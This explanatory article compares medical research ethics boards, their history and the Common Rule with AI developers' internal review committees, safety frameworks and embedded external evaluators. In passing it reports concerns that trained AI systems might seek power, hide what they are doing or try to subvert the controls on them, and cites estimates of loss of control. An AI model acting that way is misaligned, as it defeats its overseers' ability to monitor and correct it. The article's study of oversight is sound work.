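# AI ethics committees as precautionary review bodies

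## Research ethics boards and the idea of precaution

A research ethics board is a committee that decides whether research on people may begin. Its members read the study plan, consider what could happen to participants, and can refuse approval. In the United States, such a committee is legally called an institutional review board (IRB). A hospital or university that does medical research usually has its own board or relies on an outside one.

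Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up committees somewhat similar to research ethics boards. Staff, directors or outsiders judge the ethics or safety of the company's work, mostly under rules that the company wrote and can change. Some people think these committees can do for AI what research ethics boards do for medicine. Others think only review required by law can do that, or that the research ethics board is the wrong model for AI. The argument depends partly on what the medical boards have the power to do. They gained their powers slowly, after the medical profession had tried for decades to manage without them.

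### How the boards arose

The early rules for medical research did not provide for committees. In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants in a trial over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for an acceptable experiment, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first was the subject's voluntary consent. Whoever ran the experiment was responsible for ensuring that consent and for stopping if the experiment became dangerous.

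The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The declaration at first relied on the doctor's conscience. In 1975 the association added that researchers should send their protocol (the written plan of a study) to an independent committee, but only for comment and guidance rather than permission.

By then there was good reason to doubt that researchers' consciences were enough. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper described 22 studies in which researchers at leading institutions had put patients at risk, often without their knowledge or consent. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. Beecher still trusted a conscientious investigator more than any formal safeguard. The US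 Public Health Service had already begun to require formal review. From February 1966, institutions that wanted its grants had to have a committee of the researcher's colleagues review each study first. But the policy covered only grants to outsiders, and the Public Health Service was itself running the Tuskegee syphilis study, which would later do the most to turn such policies into law.

The Tuskegee syphilis study began in Alabama in 1932. Its doctors followed about 400 Black men with syphilis, and 200 without it, to see what the disease does when untreated, but did not tell the men that this was the purpose. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, the doctors passed off spinal taps, which test for syphilis of the nervous system, as a "back shot", and offered families $50 to agree to an autopsy. Penicillin became the accepted treatment of choice in 1945, according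 to the University of South Florida's *Tuskegee timeline*, but the men did not get it. The historian Allan Brandt recounts in *Racism and Research* (1978) that the Public Health Service tried on several occasions to keep them from treatment.

Experts did review the study, but only late in its course. By 1968 Peter Buxtun, an employee of the Public Health Service, had raised concerns about its ethics, and in 1969 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency then in charge, convened a panel of medical experts to consider whether to continue. One member argued for treating the men, but the panel favoured continuing the study. The CDC then secured the support of local medical societies, including, according to the University of South Florida timeline, a chapter of the National Medical Association, which represents Black physicians. No law required the CDC to consult the panel, the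 agency that ran the study chose the panel's members, and none of them was there to represent the men.

Newspaper coverage ended the study, which the panel had not stopped. Buxtun gave documents to a reporter, the story appeared in July 1972, and the government announced the end of the study that autumn. Seventy-four of the men with syphilis were still alive. At least 28, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of the disease, according to *Racism and Research*. An advisory panel told the government in March 1973 to provide medical care for the survivors, and the last of them died in January 2004, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*.

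Congress held hearings and passed the National Research Act in July 1974. The Act legally required institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to have a review board. It also created a national commission to work out the underlying ethical principles, and in 1979 the commission published three in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In practice, respect for persons means informed consent, beneficence means assessing risks and benefits, and justice means choosing subjects fairly, so that the poor or the imprisoned do not bear the risks of research that mostly helps other people.

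Federal departments at first had their own regulations. In 1991 many of them adopted a shared text, the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, or Common Rule, which they amended in 2005 and revised in 2017, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*. About 20 departments and agencies now apply it with the same or nearly the same wording, by the website PolicyRisk's count.

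### One drug trial under the Common Rule

A university hospital might want to test a new drug for heart failure on 200 patients. Half would get the drug and half a placebo, in addition to their usual medicine, and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, would pay for the trial. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the steps that follow. The rule is part 46 of title 45 of the federal regulations, so its sections have numbers such as 46.107.

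The lead researcher submits the protocol, the consent form that patients will sign and any scientific evaluation of the plan. The hospital has already promised the government in writing that it will follow the rule. It must also certify that a board has reviewed and approved the study, and nobody may start until the government has that certificate. This is a system of prior approval, in which an activity is forbidden until a named body approves it. Most commercial activity, by contrast, is allowed until somebody stops it.

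The board has at least five members (46.107). At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one mainly nonscientific ones. At least one must have no tie to the hospital, personally or through close family. A cardiologist on the board who is also working on the trial may supply information but otherwise takes no part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists, who do not vote. These minimums are modest, since four of the five members can work for the hospital whose research they review.

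A board can approve a trial only if more than half of its members attend, including at least one nonscientist, and more than half of those present vote for it. On a board of five, two votes are enough if only three members attend. If the vote is tied, the trial does not go ahead. The chair or one experienced member may conduct a quicker review alone for certain listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk, which means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. An untested heart drug would not qualify. The single reviewer can approve the research, but only a full meeting can refuse it.

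To approve the trial, the board must find that it meets every criterion in section 46.111. Risks must be as low as sound design allows. If the patients already have blood taken every month as part of their care, the researchers should use those samples where possible instead of drawing more blood. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the benefit patients may get and the importance of what researchers may learn from the trial. In judging this, the board should consider only the effects of the research itself. It should leave out the side effects of the usual medicine, which the patients would take anyway, and the long-range effects of applying the results.

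The researchers must choose patients fairly. A plan to recruit only at a clinic for the uninsured would raise questions, because people with little money may find it hard to turn down free care. Where many subjects are open to such pressure, the plan needs extra safeguards. The researchers must also protect patients' privacy and, for a trial like this one, have a plan for monitoring the data as they come in, in case patients on the drug begin to die faster than the others.

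The consent form must explain the purpose of the trial, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and the alternative treatments, and make clear that patients can leave at any time without penalty. It must not ask patients to waive their legal rights. A board can waive the consent requirement if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The heart trial poses more than minimal risk, so every patient or their legal representative must consent.

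The board can now approve the trial, require changes, or refuse. It gives its decision in writing, and if it refuses it must state its reasons and let the researcher respond.

Section 46.112 governs what happens after a refusal, and is probably the most important part of the rule for any comparison with company committees. Hospital officials may turn down a trial that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. If the board refuses the heart trial, neither a dean who thinks the board is timid nor a hospital president worried about losing the grant can authorize it. The researcher can answer the objections or change the design, but the trial still needs a board's approval. A refusal is binding in the sense that neither the people whose work is under review nor their managers may overrule it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and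 medical devices, has the same ban in its separate regulations, at eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

If the board approves the trial, it must review it again at least once a year, and more often for riskier trials, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. The researchers need its approval before they change the plan, except to remove an immediate danger to a patient. They must promptly report unexpected problems that put patients or others at risk. The board may also send someone to watch how the staff obtain consent or conduct the research.

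The board can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from what it required or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm (46.113). The harm only has to be associated with the drug; the board does not have to prove that the drug caused it. The board must give its reasons and report its decision to the researcher, the hospital and the federal department concerned.

### Which research the rule reaches

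The boards have these powers only over certain research. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to speed up clinical trials, describes IRBs as reviewing human research that the federal government funds or that the FDA regulates. The heart trial is both federally funded and FDA-regulated. If a drug company paid for the whole trial, the FDA's rules would still apply because the product is a drug. But federal law doesn't require board review when a company spends its own money on a product the FDA doesn't regulate, even if it experiments on people.

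Most of what AI companies do is privately funded and does not involve drugs or medical devices. A developer usually pays to train its own frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a general-purpose chatbot is not in itself a drug or a medical device.

Federal funding would not bring all of this work under the Common Rule either, because of how the rule defines research and human subjects. HHS's text defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that tests a feature for its own use can argue that it is not doing research. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with that person or by using private information that identifies them. Engineers testing whether a model can write malicious software may have no human subjects. Training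 a model on web pages may involve many, but the rule exempts the secondary use of identifiable information that is publicly available. Most of the users and bystanders whom a finished model might harm are not research subjects either.

Federal rules on human-subjects research do cover some AI work. If a company runs a clinical trial of a diagnostic program that counts as a medical device, the FDA's rules apply. If a university team uses a federal grant to study how volunteers behave with a chatbot, the Common Rule applies, though surveys and harmless, brief experiments with consenting adults are often exempt. A company could also recruit volunteers to see whether a model helps them through a difficult laboratory procedure. These volunteers would meet the Common Rule's definition of human subjects, but without federal funding or an FDA-regulated product, the company could run the study without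 a board's review.

Before the 2017 revision, regulators proposed extending the rule to clinical trials without federal funding but then dropped the idea, according to *Final Rule Material Overview of the Final Rule Revisions*, a summary by the CITI Program, which provides research-ethics training. Even this wider rule would have left AI development almost untouched, since the extension concerned clinical trials.

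Current changes tend towards lighter review. HHS is considering more exemptions for low-risk research and easier handling of trivial protocol changes, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The text of that proposal was still unpublished on 20 September 2026, when Gill (2026) criticised the plan in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. The FDA has been trying to bring its regulations closer to the Common Rule since at least 2022, when it issued the proposed rule *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards*. It is considering whether to require a single board for multi-site trials, as the Common Rule mostly does already.

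### Weak and strong precaution

People who want AI to have boards like those for research ethics often appeal to precaution, an idea that comes mainly from environmental policy. Most definitions of precaution come from two short texts.

The older formulation of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but still lets a government decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious enough. It also does not settle who has to prove what. Commentary in GDRC's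 *The Rio Declaration* treats anticipation as central, meaning that governments should act on incomplete evidence before the damage occurs.

The strong form goes further and requires the proposer of an activity to show that it is safe. Its best-known source is SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting. The statement places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Unlike Rio, it does not require the threatened harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), breaks the statement into four parts: the duty to prevent harm in advance; the burden of proof; an examination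 of the alternatives, including doing nothing; and an open, democratic process that involves the people affected.

Supporters of the strong form were reacting to a real imbalance in the burden of proof. According to a handbook on the principle, reprinted by California's environmental agency CalEPA (2016), the public has typically had to prove that an activity is dangerous, while chemicals and companies are treated as innocent until proven guilty.

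The weak and strong forms of precaution differ in practice when the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence on a new solvent points neither way, the weak form lets a regulator restrict it without waiting for certainty, but the regulator usually has to make a case for doing so, and the solvent stays on sale until then. The strong form keeps the solvent off the market until its maker makes the case for selling it.

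The strong form of the precautionary principle places too heavy a burden of proof on the proposer. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, resolved in *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) that the proponent of an activity should prove its "harmlessness". Hardly anything could pass that test if it were applied literally. Nobody can prove a vaccine harmless, for example, and withholding a vaccine also does harm. A more workable standard is acceptable safety. In the sense that matters for AI, precautionary review takes place before an activity starts, requires the developer to show that the activity meets this standard, and counts doubt against going ahead.

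Procedurally, research ethics boards fit this description well. A trial cannot start without the board's approval. The researcher makes the case for the trial, and the board must find that it meets each criterion, so members who cannot tell whether a risk is reasonable have no basis for approving it.

Research ethics boards are precautionary in that researchers must make their case before a trial begins, but the boards judge that case in a fairly ordinary way, by weighing risk against benefit. They can approve a trial that will quite likely hurt some of the people in it. For example, a board may approve a first trial of a toxic cancer drug if the patients have no good treatment left, they understand what they are agreeing to, and the knowledge is worth having. The Sierra Club's wording of the precautionary principle would not allow that trial.

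### Six questions for any review body

A company could set up a committee with the same mix of members as a research ethics board, including the one outsider, and the committee could still work like the Tuskegee panel of 1969. Six questions distinguish the two kinds of committee, and they apply equally to a hospital board, a committee of company directors or a government agency.

1. Does a law require the review? An institution can abandon a review that it holds by choice, perhaps just when the review becomes awkward. There are also degrees of requirement. The Common Rule is largely a condition of federal money, and a hospital that took none could avoid much of it.

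2. Does the review come before the activity? The 1969 panel met 37 years after the study had begun, when to stop it was also to admit what doctors had been doing until then. A committee that sees an AI model a week before release, with the money spent and the date announced, may be in a similar position.

3. Are the reviewers independent of the people they review? Employment is the obvious tie, but there are others. Some research ethics boards are for-profit firms outside the hospital, as HHS notes, and a firm that sells reviews has a reason to keep its customers. The Common Rule requires each board to keep a list of its members' links to the institution, stockholding included.

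4. What standard do the reviewers apply? A written test that a proposal can fail is different from a general invitation to consider ethics. It also matters whose risks count, and what follows when the evidence is unclear.

5. Can anyone overrule them? Section 46.112 takes that power away from the hospital. It does not take it from the government: the head of a federal department can waive parts of the rule for particular research, but must normally publish a notice with the justification.

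6. Who checks the reviewers? A board must keep minutes that show the votes, the reasons for any refusal and a summary of disputed points, and federal officials may inspect and copy them. If an institution seriously breaks the rule, the department can suspend or end its support for a project and hold the failure against later applications. Patients and the public have no general right under the Common Rule to see the minutes.

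## How AI companies' review committees are set up

At most large AI developers, an executive makes the final decision on whether to release a new model. Their review committees take four forms: panels of outside advisers, staff committees, board committees, and outside bodies with a formal say in the company's affairs.

Outside advisers have the least power, since a company can ignore their advice without breaking any rule. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced two such panels in late 2025, a council of experts on well-being and a Frontier Risk Council of cyber defenders and security practitioners. Coulton (2025), in a short Bloomberg notice titled *OpenAI*, described the Frontier Risk Council as an advisory group. There may be others that the public hardly knows about. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested to three oversight bodies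 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, including a Mission Advisory Council that OpenAI's published governance framework does not mention.

Staff committees do most of the reviewing. Their members know the models well but work for the executives who want to release them. Directors on a board committee can give those executives orders, at least in principle. Outside bodies with a formal say are rare, and the two best known, at Anthropic and Meta, do not approve models.

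### OpenAI's staff group

OpenAI has published more than most AI companies about who makes which decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework since April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the lower one, called High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

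The Safety Advisory Group oversees this framework. Senior management appoints its members, who are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The framework does not name them. Staff send the group one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. The group considers whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, as The Decoder noted when the framework came out.

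OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same process for regulators and is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to set up a committee that can refuse a release.

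OpenAI's governance framework is partly precautionary. The company writes that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The result was stronger safeguards. The framework also bars deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But the company decides what level is acceptable. It also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A research ethics board also uses judgment, but a federal regulation sets its criteria, and the hospital cannot rewrite them.

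OpenAI can rewrite its own governance framework. Its legal department determines which changes are needed and presents the important ones to a committee of directors "for oversight". OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts but does not have to. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks. The framework does not name these directors.

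In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version to replace the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as background a security incident involving Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and early evidence about Astra. The next change may move review earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to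 codify the practice.

It is also unclear how many staff do the testing that the advisory group relies on. The *Financial Times* reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release that Sam Altman, the chief executive, has decided on. When the company announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member, so he helped to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired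 general. By February 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversaw major releases and had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

OpenAI's review committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Two state attorneys general have made the committee's powers a condition of OpenAI's new corporate structure. The committee can ask management for reports and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, so the committee's role is more than advisory.

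However, no published OpenAI rule requires the committee to approve a model before release, so the model goes out if the committee does nothing. A heart trial, by contrast, cannot start until a research ethics board has voted for it. The committee's oversight therefore depends heavily on whether its members learn of a problem in time and understand it well enough to object, and most of what they know comes from the people whose decisions they oversee.

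That makes the members' expertise important. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee on 9 September 2026, is a well-known researcher on AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend). He had worked at OpenAI years earlier and came to the committee from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on its board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

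In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thinks that AI could soon automate AI research, and that each generation of systems might then speed up work on the next. He also thinks current training methods could lead systems to seek power and hide what they are doing, because developers train them to get as much reward as they can. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining the board because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

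He also said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to a committee that meets in private.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives much of this work to one employee, the responsible scaling officer. The officer looks after the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and handles staff reports that the company may be breaking it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Under that month's version of the policy, he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. A joint decision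 gives the officer something like a veto, although the chief executive is the officer's boss.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3, which kept the officer but dropped an earlier promise to hold back unilaterally whenever the company's safeguards fell short. The new version relies more on public reporting. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment. The reviewers can embarrass the company, but Anthropic does not need their approval to release a model.

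Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The directors can replace the chief executive, and they approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust.

The trustees have considerable influence, but it works slowly. If they thought a model unsafe, they could not forbid its release themselves and would have to persuade the directors, or choose different ones when seats came up. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this as a failsafe in case the arrangement went badly wrong, but it means investors could take away the trust's powers, whereas a hospital cannot change the Common Rule that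 governs its review board.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on staff councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. The company has named two senior managers, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, as co-chairs. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

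On paper, Google DeepMind's rule for dangerous models is closer to a research ethics board's than most companies' rules are. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels, such as the ability to give serious help with a biological attack. When a model reaches one, the team has to write a safety case, and the company may release the model only after the appropriate governance body has found the case adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the governance bodies are councils of Google's own people, and the framework does not make clear which body decides in a given case or whether Google's executives may overrule it.

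Microsoft has two separate systems. One covers uses of AI, whoever made the model. Employees must report a project to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A specialist team then carries out a sensitive-use review and sets conditions. For example, this team would review a project to help courts decide on bail, even if the software were quite simple. This system is closer to the everyday work of a research ethics board than anything in the frontier frameworks, because it covers harm to individuals and not only disasters.

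The other system covers Microsoft's most capable models. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced a model's risk to low or medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates then make the final decision. Research ethics boards also weigh risks against benefits, but at Microsoft the people doing so are responsible for the company's profits.

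Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. As they described it in 2023, neither company could release a model above a certain level of capability without the board's approval. Each company could therefore block the other's releases, though both stood to earn money from the same models. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework does not mention the board.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has perhaps the most independent committee of any AI developer, the Oversight Board. The board decides whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has promised to carry out those decisions. Meta funds the board through a trust, and its members are not Meta employees. The board does not review the release of AI models. Meta's first safety framework (February 2025) gave release decisions to what the company called a leadership team, which could ask for more tests, require more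 safeguards or approve the model. The framework did not name the team's members or give any outsider a vote. In principle, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one whose risk was high.

### What external evaluators add

All these committees depend on information from inside the company. External evaluators, which test a developer's models or check its safeguards, can supply some information that doesn't come from management. Until recently, these evaluators worked under fairly tight limits. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

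Apollo Research, another evaluator, also pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm there. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. METR had partly addressed this problem earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

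In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions.

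OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on 16 November and presented it as meeting the company's commitments under a White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

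The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. They can also read raw chains of thought, records of past training and evaluation runs, and selected internal evaluations. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

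Critics have made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The relationships may well deepen, but an employee with a serious worry about a manager is unlikely to raise it first through a process the company runs.

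The publication terms are better than METR's were in June, at least for Transluce, which has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can still ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI's September principles also give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

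Transluce's agreement has a larger gap because it bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, even though a main argument for embedding evaluators was that the worst risks may arise before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get all the findings unredacted, so the public has to rely on the committee to act on them.

The committee also settles disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and to the committee. It may also take concerns to the committee directly. Nothing in the published terms lets Transluce hold up a training run or a release, but Kolter, Christiano and their colleagues have the power to delay a model. The pilot will probably help them most by giving them, for six weeks, a source of information about OpenAI's tests other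 than the company's management.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Its protocol for the programme also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations.

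Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could judge a company that had just offered them a job. It is lenient about family and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A better standard could close these particular gaps.

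Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator may fear that the company won't invite it back after a harsh report. Transluce is now in this position, since it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. Transluce will probably be writing its first report while negotiating the second assessment. Disclosure forms can't fix this problem as long as the company chooses its assessors.

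There is a similar problem with Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks a lot like contract work. Such work isn't independent review, though there is nothing wrong with it and it may make models safer.

### The companies beside a research ethics board

The table applies the six questions to the bodies that review frontier models. The dates are those of the frameworks described above.

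| | Research ethics board | OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Anthropic (2024 and 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Microsoft (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law require the review? | Yes, if the research is federally funded or FDA-regulated | Partly: state attorneys general set conditions for the board committee | No | No | No | No |
| Does it come before the activity? | Yes, before research starts | Before release; during development for Critical models | Before release under the 2024 policy; regular risk reports since 2026 | Before release, for models at a critical level | Before deployment | Before release |
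| Are the reviewers independent? | At least one outsider; members with a conflict do not vote | Advisory group: no. Board committee: directors of the nonprofit, without the chief executive | Officer: no. Trustees: no financial stake | No, staff | No, executives | No, company leaders |
| What standard applies? | Criteria in federal regulation | Company judges that risks are sufficiently minimized | Company's own policy and published risk reports | An adequate safety case | Low or medium risk, outweighed by benefits | Risk below the company's "high" level |
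| Can anyone overrule them? | Not the institution | Advisory group: yes, the chief executive. Board committee: not management | Officer shares the decision with the chief executive | Not disclosed | Executives make the final decision | Leaders make the final decision |
| Who checks the reviewers? | Federal officials, who can inspect the minutes | Board committee; embedded assessors, on agreed terms | Board and trust; outside reviewers in some cases | Not disclosed | Internal audit and the company's board | Not disclosed |

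The companies disclose least about individual decisions. None of the five publishes its review committee's minutes or a regular count of the models the committee refused or sent back. OpenAI has named the directors on its Safety and Security Committee but does not publish a list of the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which sees every report first. Microsoft's framework does not identify the executives, or their delegates, who approve its frontier models.

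## The view that company committees can do the work

People who think company review committees can do the work of research ethics boards usually start by arguing that internal reviewers have better access to information. The staff who train a model know how it behaved in testing and which results worried them, and an internal reviewer can ask them directly. An external evaluator has to request information from the company, which can refuse.

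Company committees can also move fast. Even Meta's Oversight Board, which sits outside the company, can meet remotely on two days' notice, or less in an emergency, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Regulators are much slower. The FDA, for example, has spent years trying to align its rules with the Common Rule.

Supporters' best argument is probably that these committees can review work no law yet covers. Research ethics boards look at risks to research subjects, and under the Common Rule they should ignore the long-range effects of applying the results. With AI, those effects are often the main worry. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe a review process they built at Stanford University to fill this gap. They saw an advantage in being "unencumbered by regulatory requirements",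 because they could change the process as they learned.

An article in Fortune (2022) made a similar case to business readers. AI systems change after release, so their risks are hard to predict, and managers have few regulations to guide them. Companies as different as Microsoft and the drugmaker Merck had therefore set up AI review boards. The article cited medicine's review boards as a precedent, along with a Brookings survey in which about 66% of people thought every company should have an AI review board. The survey result shows wide support for having committees, but not whether people would be satisfied with committees alone.

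Companies can want such a review out of self-interest. Bernstein and colleagues argue that it protects a company's reputation, helps keep the public's trust, and puts the company ahead of any later regulation.

### A research ethics board for every company

Reid Blackman, a philosopher who advises companies on ethics, made the most literal version of the proposal in an April 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, "If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board". According to *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a summary from the engineers' association IEEE, the board should include engineers, product designers, lawyers, security officers and ethicists. It should also include experts in the field where the software will be used, such as a doctor for a hospital system, and at least one person from outside the company. The board should review a project as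 early as possible, preferably before research or development begins, when changes are cheap.

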